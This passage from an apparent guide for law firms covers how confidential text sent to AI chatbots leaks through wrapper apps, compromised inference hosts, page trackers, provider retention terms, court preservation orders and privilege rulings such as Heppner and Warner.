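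Images, video and audio made up about 98% of the 22.7 terabytes. The rest, which is more relevant to a professional firm, included more than 144,000 chat logs that recorded the user's prompt, the answer, the model, the time and the cost. Some contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses that users had probably typed in themselves.

Over 26,000 ZIP files held conversation summaries and the files users had attached. These may have exposed more confidential material than the logs, because someone who wants a contract summarised often types one line and attaches the contract. Some documents looked as if users had uploaded them for private analysis, and *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) mentions business documents. These descriptions are too general to show whether any of the documents came from a law or accounting firm.

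Cybernews established that companies used 302.ai for their work. It found logs from the customer-support chatbot of an unnamed sex doll manufacturer, whose customers had presumably never heard of 302.ai.

The data went offline after Cybernews contacted the company. The researchers thought the cause was probably an accident but could not be certain. They had read some of the files themselves, but found no evidence that anyone malicious had opened or copied the files. That finding does not rule out malicious access, because an outside researcher cannot normally see who else has visited a storage container, and Azure keeps detailed records of visits only if the container's owner has turned them on.

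Nothing in the case suggests a fault at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If the associate had used Claude through 302.ai, Anthropic could have deleted its copy of the merger agreement as soon as Claude replied, but 302.ai's copy would still have been in the container.

### Earlier cases of the same fault

Companies that build on other people's models have long had problems with open storage. In August 2024, Cybernews found 346,381 files belonging to WotNot, an Indian company that makes chatbots for other businesses, in a Google storage container that anyone could open. The files included passport scans and medical records (Cluley, 2024, *AI chatbot startup WotNot leaks 346,000 files*).

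An unprotected server run by Vyro AI, a Pakistani developer, leaked 116 gigabytes of live logs from three apps, according to Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* (2025). The logs contained authentication tokens, the codes that keep a user signed in. A thief with a valid token may be able to open the user's account and read chats that were never in the logs.

The largest case involved Chat & Ask AI, an app with more than 50 million users that passes their questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). An independent researcher who goes by Harry could read 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, including complete chat histories. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* explains that the developer had set up Google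 Firebase, a platform that handles logins and storage for apps, so that anyone could become an "authenticated" user and open the storage.

Harry reported the fault to the developer, Codeway, on 20 January 2026, and Codeway fixed it within hours. He also built a tool to look for the same fault elsewhere and found it in 103 of 200 iPhone apps, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. The share among all apps could be much lower, depending on how he chose the 200.

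### Theft from the companies that run the models

Intruders have stolen prompts from companies that host models for others. The security company Dragos looked for such thefts between July and November 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), by the company's chief research officer, HD Moore, reports the results.

Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web link and working keys to an empty account on Amazon's cloud. If anyone used a key or opened a link, Dragos could tell which prompt had been read. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that intruders had broken into three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the intruders took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October and began trying the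 keys within hours. The hosts were also processing real customers' requests, so Dragos thinks the intruders almost certainly copied those too.

Three is a minimum, because the method detects only thieves who use the planted Amazon keys. An intruder who wanted takeover news could have read the merger agreement, ignored the keys and left no trace.

Some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention flag. Moore wrote that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." An intruder on the server can copy the text while the model is processing it.

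NEAR AI hosts models and sells a "confidential" mode built on hardware meant to shield data from the machine's own operator. On 8 November, an intruder got into its systems through a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran its models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) states that the intruder could have seen requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

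Together AI, another host, told customers in *Security event* (Together AI, 2026) that a leak had affected a subset of prompts from June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had collected samples of real requests for software testing and stored them in a private online repository. One of its AI coding agents then mistakenly published a credential for the repository, and an intruder used it to download the samples. They included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted, so Together may well be one of Dragos's three unnamed hosts.

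### Companies the customer never chose

Customers often don't know that a particular hosting company exists. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the hosting company Fireworks AI disclosed a breach, its second, that exposed some chats with Notion AI, the assistant in a popular app for notes and documents. An accountant who asked Notion AI to tidy up notes of a client meeting would have seen only Notion's name.

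Hosts may also forward text to another company. Dragos noticed that one Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They opened about two-thirds of the links in requests marked for zero data retention or no data collection, so the markings evidently gave no protection. Reuters reported that the lab was MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026).

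MiniMax explained on 24 November that a security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in its logs and opened some of them. It has since deleted the addresses and disabled the system on the forwarding routes it has confirmed. It says it found no sign that the prompts themselves had reached anyone else. The News International describes a more serious leak, in which unidentified parties obtained confidential data. By MiniMax's account, the provider kept and used material it had been asked not to keep. A web address can itself be confidential. If the associate had pasted in a shared link to the translated agreement, MiniMax's system could have opened the translation.

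Resellers are probably the least accountable companies on the route. Some marketplaces send each request to the seller with the lowest price, and a seller who turns on logging can read and keep the prompts. The sellers Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community. A merger agreement could therefore end up on the computer of someone whose name nobody else on the route knows.

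OpenRouter, a large aggregator, responded to Dragos's findings by removing three hosts and withdrawing zero data retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one host's entry point for one model), some of them as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The company is now checking network routes to find out where hosts may be forwarding requests to third parties. A law firm that buys from an aggregator can hardly be expected to know whether this is happening when the aggregator itself has to investigate.

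A guest commentator for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, writes that buyers may lack both the bargaining power and the technical means to see further up the supply chain, while each supplier can reasonably argue that it is only one link. As a result, people tend to assume suppliers are trustworthy instead of checking.

### Scripts that read the page

Text can also leak through the web page where the user types it. Most commercial websites load scripts from other companies to measure visits, place advertisements or run a customer-support window. These scripts can read what is on the page, which on a chatbot site includes the user's conversation.

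Conversation titles are the most common way confidential material reaches trackers. When a law firm associate pastes an acquisition agreement into a chatbot, the chatbot generates a title for the conversation, perhaps "Corvane purchase of Brennfeld Keramik", and often makes it the title of the web page. An analytics script that collects page titles then records the names of the buyer and the target, even if it never collects the agreement itself. If another script took the associate's work email address from the sign-up form, its owner may also know which law firm is acting.

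In *Tracking Conversations*, released in April 2026, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues at the University of California, Davis tested 20 popular chatbots for such leaks. They opened a new account on each, typed "pregnancy test near me" in Chrome and recorded all the traffic until the answer was complete. They then searched the traffic for the prompt, the chat's title and address, and the user's name and email, including encoded and scrambled versions.

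Seventeen of the 20 sent something to at least one other company.

| Chatbot | What it sent | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Genspark, SeaArt, ChatOn | The prompt and readable parts of the answer | Microsoft Clarity, which records visits so that site owners can replay them |
| Genspark | The full prompt | Google Maps |
| Kimi | The page title, with words from the prompt | Google's advertising services |
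| Claude, Manus | The page title, with words from the prompt | Intercom, which runs customer-support windows |
| 15 of the 20 | The chat's address or identifier | Advertising, analytics or social media companies |
| Gemini, Meta AI, Duck.ai | Nothing | No outside company |

On some chatbots, anyone who has a chat's web address can open the chat, although the address does not reveal what the conversation says. SeaArt sent chat identifiers to 12 destinations, including TikTok and Yandex.

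Seven of the chatbots offered a private or temporary mode, which greatly reduced tracking. Most professionals would use this mode to keep a chat out of their history, without expecting it to affect tracking by advertisers.

Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) audited more platforms and used them for longer in *Penny for Your Prompts*, released in October 2026 ahead of formal publication. Their 42 platforms included 25 general chatbots and 17 tools for health, legal or educational questions. Between 6 and 20 May 2026 they created accounts, sent a prompt, sent a second one in a new chat, and switched back and forth between the two chats. They accepted any cookie notices that appeared. To trace each leak to the click that caused it, they separately used a modified browser that logs what each script does.

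Researchers found that 21 platforms sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent users' prompts word for word. A chatbot creates the title only after the first prompt, so a test that ends with the first answer, without switching between chats, can miss the title leak. Of the 13 general chatbots that leaked conversation content, 11 also sent the user's email address to trackers.

By these totals, at least eight of the 17 specialised tools leaked titles, about the same rate as the general chatbots. People who choose a tool made for legal or medical questions might have expected a lower rate.

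Four of the 17 were legal tools: LawConnect, NyayGuru, AI Lawyer and TheLawGPT. The researchers asked each a general question about criminal law and one about immigration status. We can't tell from the overall totals how many of the four leaked; it could be none or all of them. The risk falls mainly on clients, since someone worried about their right to stay in a country may well ask a free legal chatbot before a lawyer. The researchers left out products without free public access, so the audit does not cover the expensive research and drafting tools that large firms buy. Jazlan and colleagues tested no legal tools.

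Not every recipient in these results is an outsider. Jazlan and colleagues counted any company with a different owner from the provider as a third party, while Bekos and colleagues counted only trackers and advertisers, leaving out infrastructure such as payment processors. Intercom presumably handles Anthropic's support messages under contract, which would make it part of the provider, but an advertising network that uses the text for its own business is an outsider. The recordings show only where the data went, so a firm would have to ask what the recipient is allowed to do with it.

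### Checks before buying

A firm can check for trackers in an afternoon without the supplier's help. Someone opens a trial account, turns on the browser's log of network traffic, and sends a prompt about an invented company with an unusual name. They then start a second chat, return to the first, and search the log for the name. A plain search misses encoded text, which Jazlan and colleagues decoded before searching. The log also cannot show what the supplier passes on from its own servers. Microsoft Copilot, for example, sends its Clarity data to an address on its own site. The trial should use the type of account the firm means to buy, because a paid business version may load different scripts.

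Outsiders found the open storage at 302.ai, WotNot and Chat & Ask AI, so a security tester hired before purchase could probably have found it too. A customer needs the supplier's permission for such a test, so it is easier to ask for the latest independent test report and check that it covers the places where the supplier stores prompts and attachments. A clean report describes the system only at the time of the test, and a later configuration error can expose the storage again.

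To find subcontractors, a firm should ask the supplier to name every company that receives the text, including whoever runs the model. European law requires a supplier that handles personal data for a customer to get the customer's written authorisation before it brings in another company, and to impose the same data protection obligations on that company. A firm can easily rule out a supplier that cannot produce a list, but a list may still be wrong if a host forwards requests without telling the supplier.

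Few checks would have revealed the intruders, since the hosts themselves did not know about them. A firm could plant bait as Dragos did, but it would need to plant a lot. Suppose an intruder copies everything a host processes for six hours in a 30-day month. If the firm sends one bait prompt a day at random times, the intruder has about a 22% chance of copying at least one. If the firm sends one every hour, the intruder would copy about six, but the firm would learn of the intrusion only if the intruder used one.

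Dragos advises customers to choose the hosts themselves, check that privacy settings change where requests go, and avoid reseller marketplaces. On OpenRouter, for instance, turning off training excludes only hosts that train on prompts. Hosts that only store prompts remain available unless the customer also changes a separate data collection setting. Sending text directly to the company that runs the model removes most of the other recipients, though a breach at that company can still expose the text.

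A contract with the model's developer does not protect against most of these faults. Even if the law firm has excellent terms with Anthropic, they apply only to the firm's own account. When the associate reaches Claude through 302.ai, the request arrives on an account that belongs to 302.ai or another intermediary, and Anthropic cannot tell that the text came from the firm. The contract also does not cover the wrapper's storage container or the scripts on its pages. With open-weight models, the developer may not be involved at all. The prompts that leaked from Together were for three models developed by other companies, and the fault was entirely Together's.

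## Contract terms and a court order to keep deleted chats

A law firm that buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has one contract to read instead of several. The contract sets out what the provider may do with a merger agreement, but all three companies reserve the right to keep text for as long as the law requires. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted, and the order covered one of the business plans that small firms buy.

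### Personal and business accounts

The associate who translated the merger agreement on a personal account had accepted consumer terms. The table compares those terms with the ones a firm would get. The Claude terms come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and the version for business customers, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* The Gemini terms are those Google published in May 2026.

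| Account | Training on chats | Usual storage | Copies that can last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Depends on the user's settings | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Chats already separated from the account |
| Claude, personal | Depends on the user's settings | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | 5 years, de-identified, if training is on; 2 years if flagged as misuse |
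| Gemini, personal | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | 18 months by default; 72 hours with "Keep Activity" off | 3 years if a human reviewer has seen the chat |
| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | Not by default | Until the user or a workspace policy deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Saved files, in backups for up to 30 more days |
| Claude Team and Enterprise | Not without permission | Until the user or an organisation's policy deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | 2 years if flagged as misuse; 5 years if sent as feedback |
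| Gemini app in Google Workspace | Not without permission | 18 months by default (administrators can choose 3 or 36); 72 hours with history off | 18 months if sent as feedback |

Google's default consumer terms are the least suitable for client work. Human reviewers read a sample of the chats, and Google keeps what they have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat. Google separates the chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. That hides the associate's name, but the merger agreement still contains the companies' names. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* asks users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

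An associate who had switched off "Keep Activity" would have had the shortest storage period of the three consumer products. But if they had then rated the translation, for example with a thumbs-down, Google could have collected the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploads, and kept them for up to three years. A reviewer could then have seen the whole agreement.

Business customers get a better promise on training than consumers do, but providers often keep their chats just as long. Anthropic's Compliance API lets an organisation inspect what its staff do with Claude. To support it, Anthropic stores transcripts from Cowork and Claude Code, two apps that run on the user's own computer. *API and data retention* says Anthropic keeps these transcripts for six years unless the organisation has set a shorter period for its conversations. A firm that told a client it deletes AI chats after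 90 days would need to check that this setting had been changed.

The type of account also changes who is responsible for the data. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* does not apply to employer-provided accounts. For those, the employer is the controller (in European law, the party that decides why and how personal data is used), and Anthropic acts on its behalf. For personal accounts, Anthropic is the controller. A lawyer who pays for a personal plan and turns training off may get about the same storage period as a colleague on a Team plan, but the firm has no enforceable agreement covering the personal account.

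No account in the table is exempt from legal demands. Google lists legal process and enforceable government requests among its reasons for using consumers' data, and OpenAI and Anthropic both make an exception to deletion where the law requires it. (Judges have also looked at such clauses when deciding whether a user's chats were confidential enough for legal privilege.)

### The order to keep deleted chats

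The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They argued that people were using ChatGPT to read articles they would otherwise have paid for, and that deleted chats might prove it. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the case, suggested that users who heard about the lawsuit might delete chats to hide what they had done, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats*. She refused the publishers' request to preserve deleted chats at that point, but asked why OpenAI could not set them aside and anonymise them.

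In May she ordered OpenAI to do roughly that. Suppose the associate had deleted the merger chat on 20 May 2025. It would have disappeared from the account at once, with no sign that the order applied. OpenAI would normally have erased its own copy by 19 June, but the order required it to keep that copy in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and the API unless the customer had a zero data retention agreement. It did not cover the version for universities or ChatGPT Enterprise, whose exclusion the judge confirmed at a hearing on 27 May. OpenAI does not train on Team or Enterprise chats by default, but that promise did not determine which accounts the order covered. A ten-lawyer firm on a Team plan was covered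 just as a free user was, even though Team is a business product.

OpenAI called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary" and appealed. It made that statement as a party to the lawsuit, but the statement's list of accounts is specific, and customers could have checked it against the court's record. When users asked whether the order broke European data protection law, OpenAI said only that it had to comply and that it disagreed with the demand.

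OpenAI's duty to keep deleted chats lasted a little over four months. *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) describes an order of 9 October that freed the company from having to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". OpenAI says its obligation ended on 26 September, so the October order presumably confirmed an earlier cut-off.

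At that point, OpenAI did not delete all the chats it had already set aside. In October 2025 it was still storing a limited set of user data from April to September, though it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep data from accounts that the Times had flagged. The set probably starts in April because a chat deleted in mid-April was still waiting for erasure when the order arrived in May.

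### Twenty million chats

The publishers also wanted to read chats. On 7 November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them, and in early December she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

The sample must consist largely of chats that users had left in their history rather than deleted chats. It was a random selection of chats from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). A chat that its user deleted in 2024 should have been gone long before the preservation order. The sample excluded Enterprise, Business (formerly Team), university and API customers.

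OpenAI had proposed searching the sample and producing only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. The judge rejected this because the other chats could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. A lawyer's chat about a merger could therefore count as evidence because it was unrelated to the publishers' work.

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes three safeguards for users that she relied on. The sample was far smaller than the tens of billions of chats OpenAI held, OpenAI removed identifying details, and a protective order restricts what the parties may do with the material. On 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations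 to news outlets* (2026). That test is deferential, so his ruling doesn't show that he would have made the same decision himself.

The first safeguard protects a firm less than it protects an individual. If OpenAI held 20 billion chats, each had a one in 1,000 chance of selection. A firm whose lawyers had left 500 chats on personal accounts during those two years then had about a 39% chance that at least one was in the sample. If OpenAI held 50 billion, the firm's chance was about 18%.

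Removing identifying details also protects someone asking about a rash better than a company described as the only German maker of a particular component, because that description can identify the company. The protective order is the most important safeguard for a merger agreement, because it binds the people who read the chats. Those readers are entitled to see the chats, so their access is disclosure rather than leakage, though this may not reassure the client.

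In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

### What a no-training clause prevents

Those 88 million logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted books and news articles. OpenAI probably needed the filter because its models sometimes repeated text from their training data.

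A no-training clause deals with this risk. If OpenAI never trains on the merger agreement, later models cannot learn passages from it and repeat them in response to a competitor's prompt.

As with Samsung's code, the risk is probably small for a document that somebody pasted once. The publishers' lawsuit is a poor guide to what would happen to a client's contract, because a popular news article exists in many copies across the web. But a filter can presumably block only text that the company knows it should protect, and nobody would have added the merger agreement to a list of protected text.

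Firms need a clause barring training on their data before they upload anything, because a provider cannot easily take text back out of a model. Anthropic tells consumers who turn training off that it will not use their chats in future training, but that the data stays in models already trained and in training runs under way. Deleting a chat does not remove its data from those models or training runs either.

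An administrator can also remove the protection against training. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic may train on a business customer's content if the customer turns on Development Partner Mode. A firm that has promised its clients no training should restrict who can change that setting.

The clause addresses the American Bar Association's concern about tools that learn from client material, but it would not have exempted chats from the preservation order. A lawyer who relies on the clause alone has not dealt with how the material is stored.

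### Text that nobody stored

OpenAI's deletion terms had always made an exception for legal obligations, so it did not break them by obeying the court. A provider's contract cannot override a court order, so a firm that relies on deletion is assuming that no court will order the chats kept first.

The order did not affect customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had no copy of their text. It applied to log data that OpenAI "would otherwise" have deleted, which means a log had to exist already. A court could conceivably order a provider to start recording, but this court did not.

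OpenAI offers zero data retention on its API to customers it has approved. Anthropic offers it, also subject to approval, for its API and its coding tool, but not for the ordinary Claude chat window, even on an Enterprise account. Most lawyers work in a chat window, so a firm that wants zero data retention usually needs software that connects to the API, either its own or a supplier's.

Some features store text even when the option is on. If the firm's software sends the merger agreement to Claude as a PDF inside the request, Anthropic does not keep it after replying. If the software first uploads the PDF through Anthropic's Files API, so that staff can ask about it repeatedly, Anthropic stores it until somebody deletes it or it reaches an expiry date. OpenAI's file storage works in a similar way. Anthropic warns customers not to expect the API to refuse such a request, so the firm may not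 notice that its arrangement does not cover the file. The firm can ask whoever wrote the software which method it uses.

Another exception is that Anthropic may keep the text of a session for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as possible misuse. This will seldom affect a merger agreement, but a criminal defence lawyer's files may describe fraud, hacking or weapons in detail, and the software could mistake the lawyer's work for misuse. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Its staff review them, and the law requires it to report such material. Lawyers on either side of a prosecution over such material should not put the evidence into these services.

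### New models, new terms

In June 2026 Anthropic made the option unavailable for its strongest models. It began requiring 30 days' storage for Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, and now requires it for their successors, including Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests, so the company wants to analyse requests together. Its staff cannot read the stored text by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as when software has flagged it, and the system logs each access.

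Under the contract terms, this rule overrides any earlier promise of zero data retention. A firm that had negotiated zero retention in 2025 could have found that it did not apply to the model its lawyers most wanted to use. Anthropic's API rejects requests to Fable 5 from customers who have not turned storage on, so the company did not start storing their text without notice.

OpenAI took the opposite approach in August, when it announced Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Software looks for misuse across related requests while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only a signal about the type and severity of the problem. However, OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models. In cases of severe risk, its staff may then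 read flagged text.

Anthropic followed in September with a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which also lets customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* credits the change to more than 100 organisations, many of which had found the 30-day rule difficult. Some must follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, and wanted their own people to do any human review. During the phased rollout, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Anthropic may withdraw that arrangement.

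Both systems still leave a stored copy, but the firm holds it. A court could order the firm to preserve that copy, and an opponent could request it in discovery. The client is still better off than ChatGPT users were, because the firm would receive the demand and could claim privilege before handing anything over. The firm also has one more store of client material to secure and eventually delete.

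### What a small firm can get

Small firms like those Diab describes are unlikely to build software on an API or negotiate successfully with OpenAI, so in practice they choose among standard business plans.

On paper, the Gemini app in Google Workspace has the best storage terms of these. Google does not train on customers' chats or let people review them without permission, and an administrator can cut storage to 72 hours by turning off conversation history. Lawyers then lose their old chats, which is a problem for anyone who returns to a matter after a week. The 72-hour limit doesn't apply to every Gemini product. Gemini Notebook, Google's research tool, drops questions when the session ends but keeps uploaded files until the user deletes them.

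A preservation order still applies when a provider stores chats only briefly, but it covers fewer past chats. If ten lawyers each have ten chats a working day, a provider with 72-hour storage holds at most 300 of their chats on the day an order arrives. With Google's default of 18 months, it holds nearly 38,000. The order would also cover the lawyers' later chats, so they would need to hear about it quickly and stop using the tool.

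ChatGPT Business and Claude Team are reasonable choices for a firm that prefers those models, as long as someone deletes the chats. Under both plans, deletion is largely up to individual users unless the firm has set a policy, and people forget. Many firms already have a checklist for closing files, and they could add deleting the matter's chats to it.

The third route is specialist legal software whose supplier has its own zero data retention agreement with the model's provider. Anthropic lets certain products extend this option to their business customers. This may be the only way a small firm can get zero data retention, but the supplier will often store the documents itself, which raises the questions about intermediaries again.

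A personal plan does not belong on the list, even a paid one with training turned off, because the firm would have no contract to enforce.

### What clients can require

Corporate clients often give their law firms written rules, known as outside counsel guidelines, on topics such as billing, staffing and data security. A firm that accepts them is bound by them, so a client can demand stricter terms than any regulator does, including a complete ban on using AI in its matters.

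The wording of a client's rule matters more than the client may realise. A rule worded only as "no training on our data" would have allowed the merger agreement into a ChatGPT Team account in May 2025, where OpenAI would have had to keep it after the firm deleted it. A stricter rule requiring "zero data retention", read strictly, rules out the Claude chat window on every plan, including Enterprise. A firm might sign it without knowing that its lawyers break it daily.

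A more workable rule would name the products and account types the firm may use and set a maximum storage period in days. It would also require the client's approval before the firm moves to a new model, since Anthropic's terms changed with the model in June 2026. The client could ask the firm to report promptly any court order that affects the client's text. The firm can promise this, but it depends on the provider to tell it about the order.

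Rules like these can take a lot of work to follow. Large companies told Anthropic that whenever they add a vendor that stores their data, they have to notify all their customers and update contracts. A small firm with 40 corporate clients, each with its own guidelines, could have to do the same on a smaller scale every time it changed its AI tool. It might reasonably apply the strictest client's rules to all its clients.

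## Heppner and Munir: what uploading does to legal privilege

A contract can limit what a provider does with a client's text, but a court decides whether that text is still privileged once the provider has it. Two decisions on this question became public in the same week of February 2026, one from a federal court in New York and one from an immigration tribunal in London. At face value, they mean that anyone who puts privileged material into a public AI tool loses the privilege, but neither result depended on that point, and the reasoning in both has problems.

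### Thirty-one documents made with Claude

Bradley Heppner was an executive of several companies, including the publicly traded GWG Holdings. In October 2025 a grand jury charged him with fraud, alleging that GWG's investors had lost more than $150 million. FBI agents searched his home the following month and seized about 31 documents that recorded his conversations with Claude. He had created the documents after he received a subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation. According to his lawyers, they outlined a defence strategy and the arguments he might make.

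Heppner's lawyers claimed privilege. They argued that he had typed in information they had given him, that he had made the documents to talk to them, and that he had then shared the contents with them. They conceded that they had not told him to use Claude. The prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the judge had ruled.

In *United States v. Heppner*, District Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) held that neither privilege nor work product protected the documents. He ruled at a hearing on 10 February and published his reasons a week later. He split privilege into three tests (a communication between client and lawyer, confidentiality, and the purpose of obtaining legal advice) and thought the documents failed at least two and perhaps all three.

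Judge Rakoff's simplest reason for rejecting the privilege claim in Heppner was that Claude is not a lawyer, which he said was enough on its own. Some commentators had argued that typing into Claude is more like using an online word processor than talking to somebody. Rakoff answered that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either, and that privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", for instance with a lawyer who owes duties to the client.

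Rakoff also found that the conversations were not confidential. Under the February 2025 privacy policy he cited, Anthropic collected prompts and answers, used them to train Claude, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. It could disclose personal data in connection with a dispute even without a subpoena. Rakoff quoted the January ruling on the 20 million ChatGPT logs in the *New York Times* case, which found that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily gave to a company that stores them. Those logs were anonymised, so the ruling is weak support for opening the files of a named defendant.

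Rakoff called the question of purpose a closer one. Because Heppner had acted on his own initiative, the issue was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude, not whether he planned to discuss the results with his lawyers. The prosecutors had asked Claude whether it could give legal advice and filed its reply, which was that it was not a lawyer and could not provide formal advice. This proves little about Heppner's purpose, because someone who asks a chatbot how to answer a fraud charge presumably wants legal advice even if the chatbot says it can't provide it.

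Heppner later gave the documents to his lawyers, but giving a lawyer a document that is not already privileged does not make it privileged.

FBI agents took the documents from Heppner's home, and Anthropic did not leak anything. Zero data retention would therefore not have kept the documents from the FBI, but it might have strengthened his claim that the conversations were confidential.

### A footnote about the lawyers' advice

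At the hearing, Heppner's counsel suggested in passing that the documents might be privileged because they contained information from his lawyers. Rakoff wrote in a footnote that even if some of that information was privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

For a law firm, the footnote matters more than the rest of the opinion. Heppner wanted privilege for new documents he had written with a chatbot, whereas the associate who pasted in the merger agreement with the partner's margin notes would want to keep a privilege the notes already had. It would not matter that ChatGPT is not a lawyer. The court would ask only whether pasting the notes had given up their confidentiality, a question Rakoff addressed in two sentences.

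Rakoff gave two separate reasons, and the first is much broader. He wrote that Heppner had waived privilege "just as if he had shared it with any other third party". Taken literally, this would also apply to an enterprise account and perhaps to an email provider. He added that, given Anthropic's privacy policy, Heppner could not reasonably expect his inputs to stay private. A firm whose contract promises confidentiality could distinguish its case on this second point.

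The associate's client would have another argument not open to Heppner, who typed in the information himself. Privilege belongs to the client, so a client who never agreed to the upload could argue that the associate had no authority to waive it.

### Why Warner kept her chats

Rakoff rejected the work product claim because he read the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking. It covers material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel", and Heppner had acted alone. His lawyers conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but did not reflect that strategy when he made them. McGuireWoods (2026), in *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues*, found the work product ruling surprising.

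On the day of Rakoff's hearing, a court in Michigan reached the opposite result. Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco in an employment case and representing herself after her lawyers had withdrawn. The defendants demanded everything concerning her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, refused to order her to hand it over.

The difference lies mainly in Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3), which protects documents that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of litigation. The rule therefore covered Warner's own preparation, even though no lawyer had asked for it.

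Patti also had to decide whether she had lost work product protection by using ChatGPT. Unlike privilege, that protection is lost only if the material is disclosed to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. Patti did not think disclosure to OpenAI came close to meeting that test. He described ChatGPT and similar programs as "tools, not persons", even though people may be running them behind the scenes.

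Rakoff did not decide whether sharing material with AI waives work-product protection, because he found no work product. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) misreads *Heppner* by listing it as a case in which sharing material with AI waived the protection.

Whether AI chats are protected may not depend on whether a case is civil or criminal. The criminal rules also protect documents a defendant makes while preparing a defence (Rule 16(b)(2)(A)). Heppner relied on that rule, but Rakoff held that it limits only what a defendant must hand over in pretrial discovery, and the FBI had seized these documents under a warrant. Rakoff also disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card*, a civil case in his own court, where a magistrate judge had protected material without proof that a lawyer had directed it. He might therefore read work product just as narrowly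 in a civil case.

*Warner* is also an imperfect precedent, because Patti had other reasons to deny the defendants' demand. It came after the deadline, and he thought the material was irrelevant or not worth the trouble of producing. He added work product as a further reason in case he was wrong about those.

Neither ruling on work product would help the associate, because negotiating a friendly merger is not preparation for a lawsuit. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) make the same point about clients who want to understand a contract or organise papers for a tax question. They explain that privilege is the only protection available to these clients.

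### What the London tribunal was deciding

Lawyers often call the London decision *Munir*, after one of the two people whose cases the Upper Tribunal heard together. The uploads occurred in the other case, whose appellant the tribunal anonymised as "UK". According to the Law Gazette, the tribunal published the decision on 19 February 2026, two days after Rakoff's opinion, but had issued it in November 2025, so the judges could not have known about *Heppner* when they wrote it.

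The judges had called in the representatives from both cases to explain citations of authorities that did not exist. One representative, the immigration adviser Tahir Mohammed, had cited a case called *Horleston*, and thought he might have found it through Google's AI Mode. He also told the judges that he used ChatGPT for other work. He had pasted in his draft emails explaining Home Office decisions to clients so that ChatGPT could improve them, and had uploaded the decision letters to get summaries.

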